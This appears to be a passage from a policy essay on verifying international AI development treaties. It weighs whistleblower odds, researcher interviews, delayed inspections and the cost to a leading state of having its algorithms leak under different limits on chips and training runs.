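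A large secret project is vulnerable to whistleblowers because many people have to know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If each person's chance is only 0.1 per cent, the total falls to about 18 per cent. A government could lower it further by choosing loyal staff, keeping them in small groups and punishing anyone who talks. Whistleblower protections in a treaty may not reassure someone whose own government would treat the report as treason.

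People also take know-how with them when they leave. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* expects this to be the main way algorithms would leak from a guarded research centre whose staff could go home. Its strictest version therefore does not let staff leave, but few good researchers would accept this for long.

Interviewers can reduce the risk by asking narrow questions, such as whether someone has worked at an undeclared site, how many chips it had and who else was there, without asking how the models were trained. A whistleblower is harder to control, and may hand over a folder of code to prove that a banned project exists. The prover might also suspect that a rival's interview programme was a way to recruit spies, especially if the interviewers worked for the rival's government rather than an international body.

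Knowing about a violation does not guarantee a response. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to enforce it.

### Where the positions really differ

If a secret loses its value quickly, states can protect it by delaying inspection. When rivals are likely to find a method within three months anyway, inspectors could agree not to see it until then, and the prover would lose little. But the delay would give cheating more time to go undetected. In Gan's scenario, a country that secretly resumed work two years into a pause would reach the frontier before a verifier with a six-month delay could detect it. If the most important methods stay valuable for years, delay will not protect them, and a system that hides them is worth much more money and effort.

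The larger the leader's algorithmic advantage, the more it loses by sharing its algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the closest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, not far from the eight-month lead in *Is it Actually a Deal?* Both figures describe finished models, so they combine the effects of better methods and more chips. If the American lead comes mostly from chips, the United States could publish its methods and keep much of its lead, at least until a treaty evened out the chips as well. If the lead comes mostly from methods, the United States would give up much more than it gained if both sides shared theirs.

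The harm from a leak also depends on whether the agreement stops a rival from using what it learns. Suppose an American inspector brings home a Chinese method that halves the compute needed to train a model. Under a cap on chips alone, American developers could use it immediately, doubling the training they could do with each permitted chip. Under MIRI's draft, they could not use it in any run above 10²⁴ operations without breaking the treaty. Under Plan A, the method would already be public, so the inspector would gain nothing, but a hidden project anywhere in the world could use it too. A state worried about losing its methods might therefore be safer under a strict limit on training than under a looser one, even if the strict limit lets inspectors see more.
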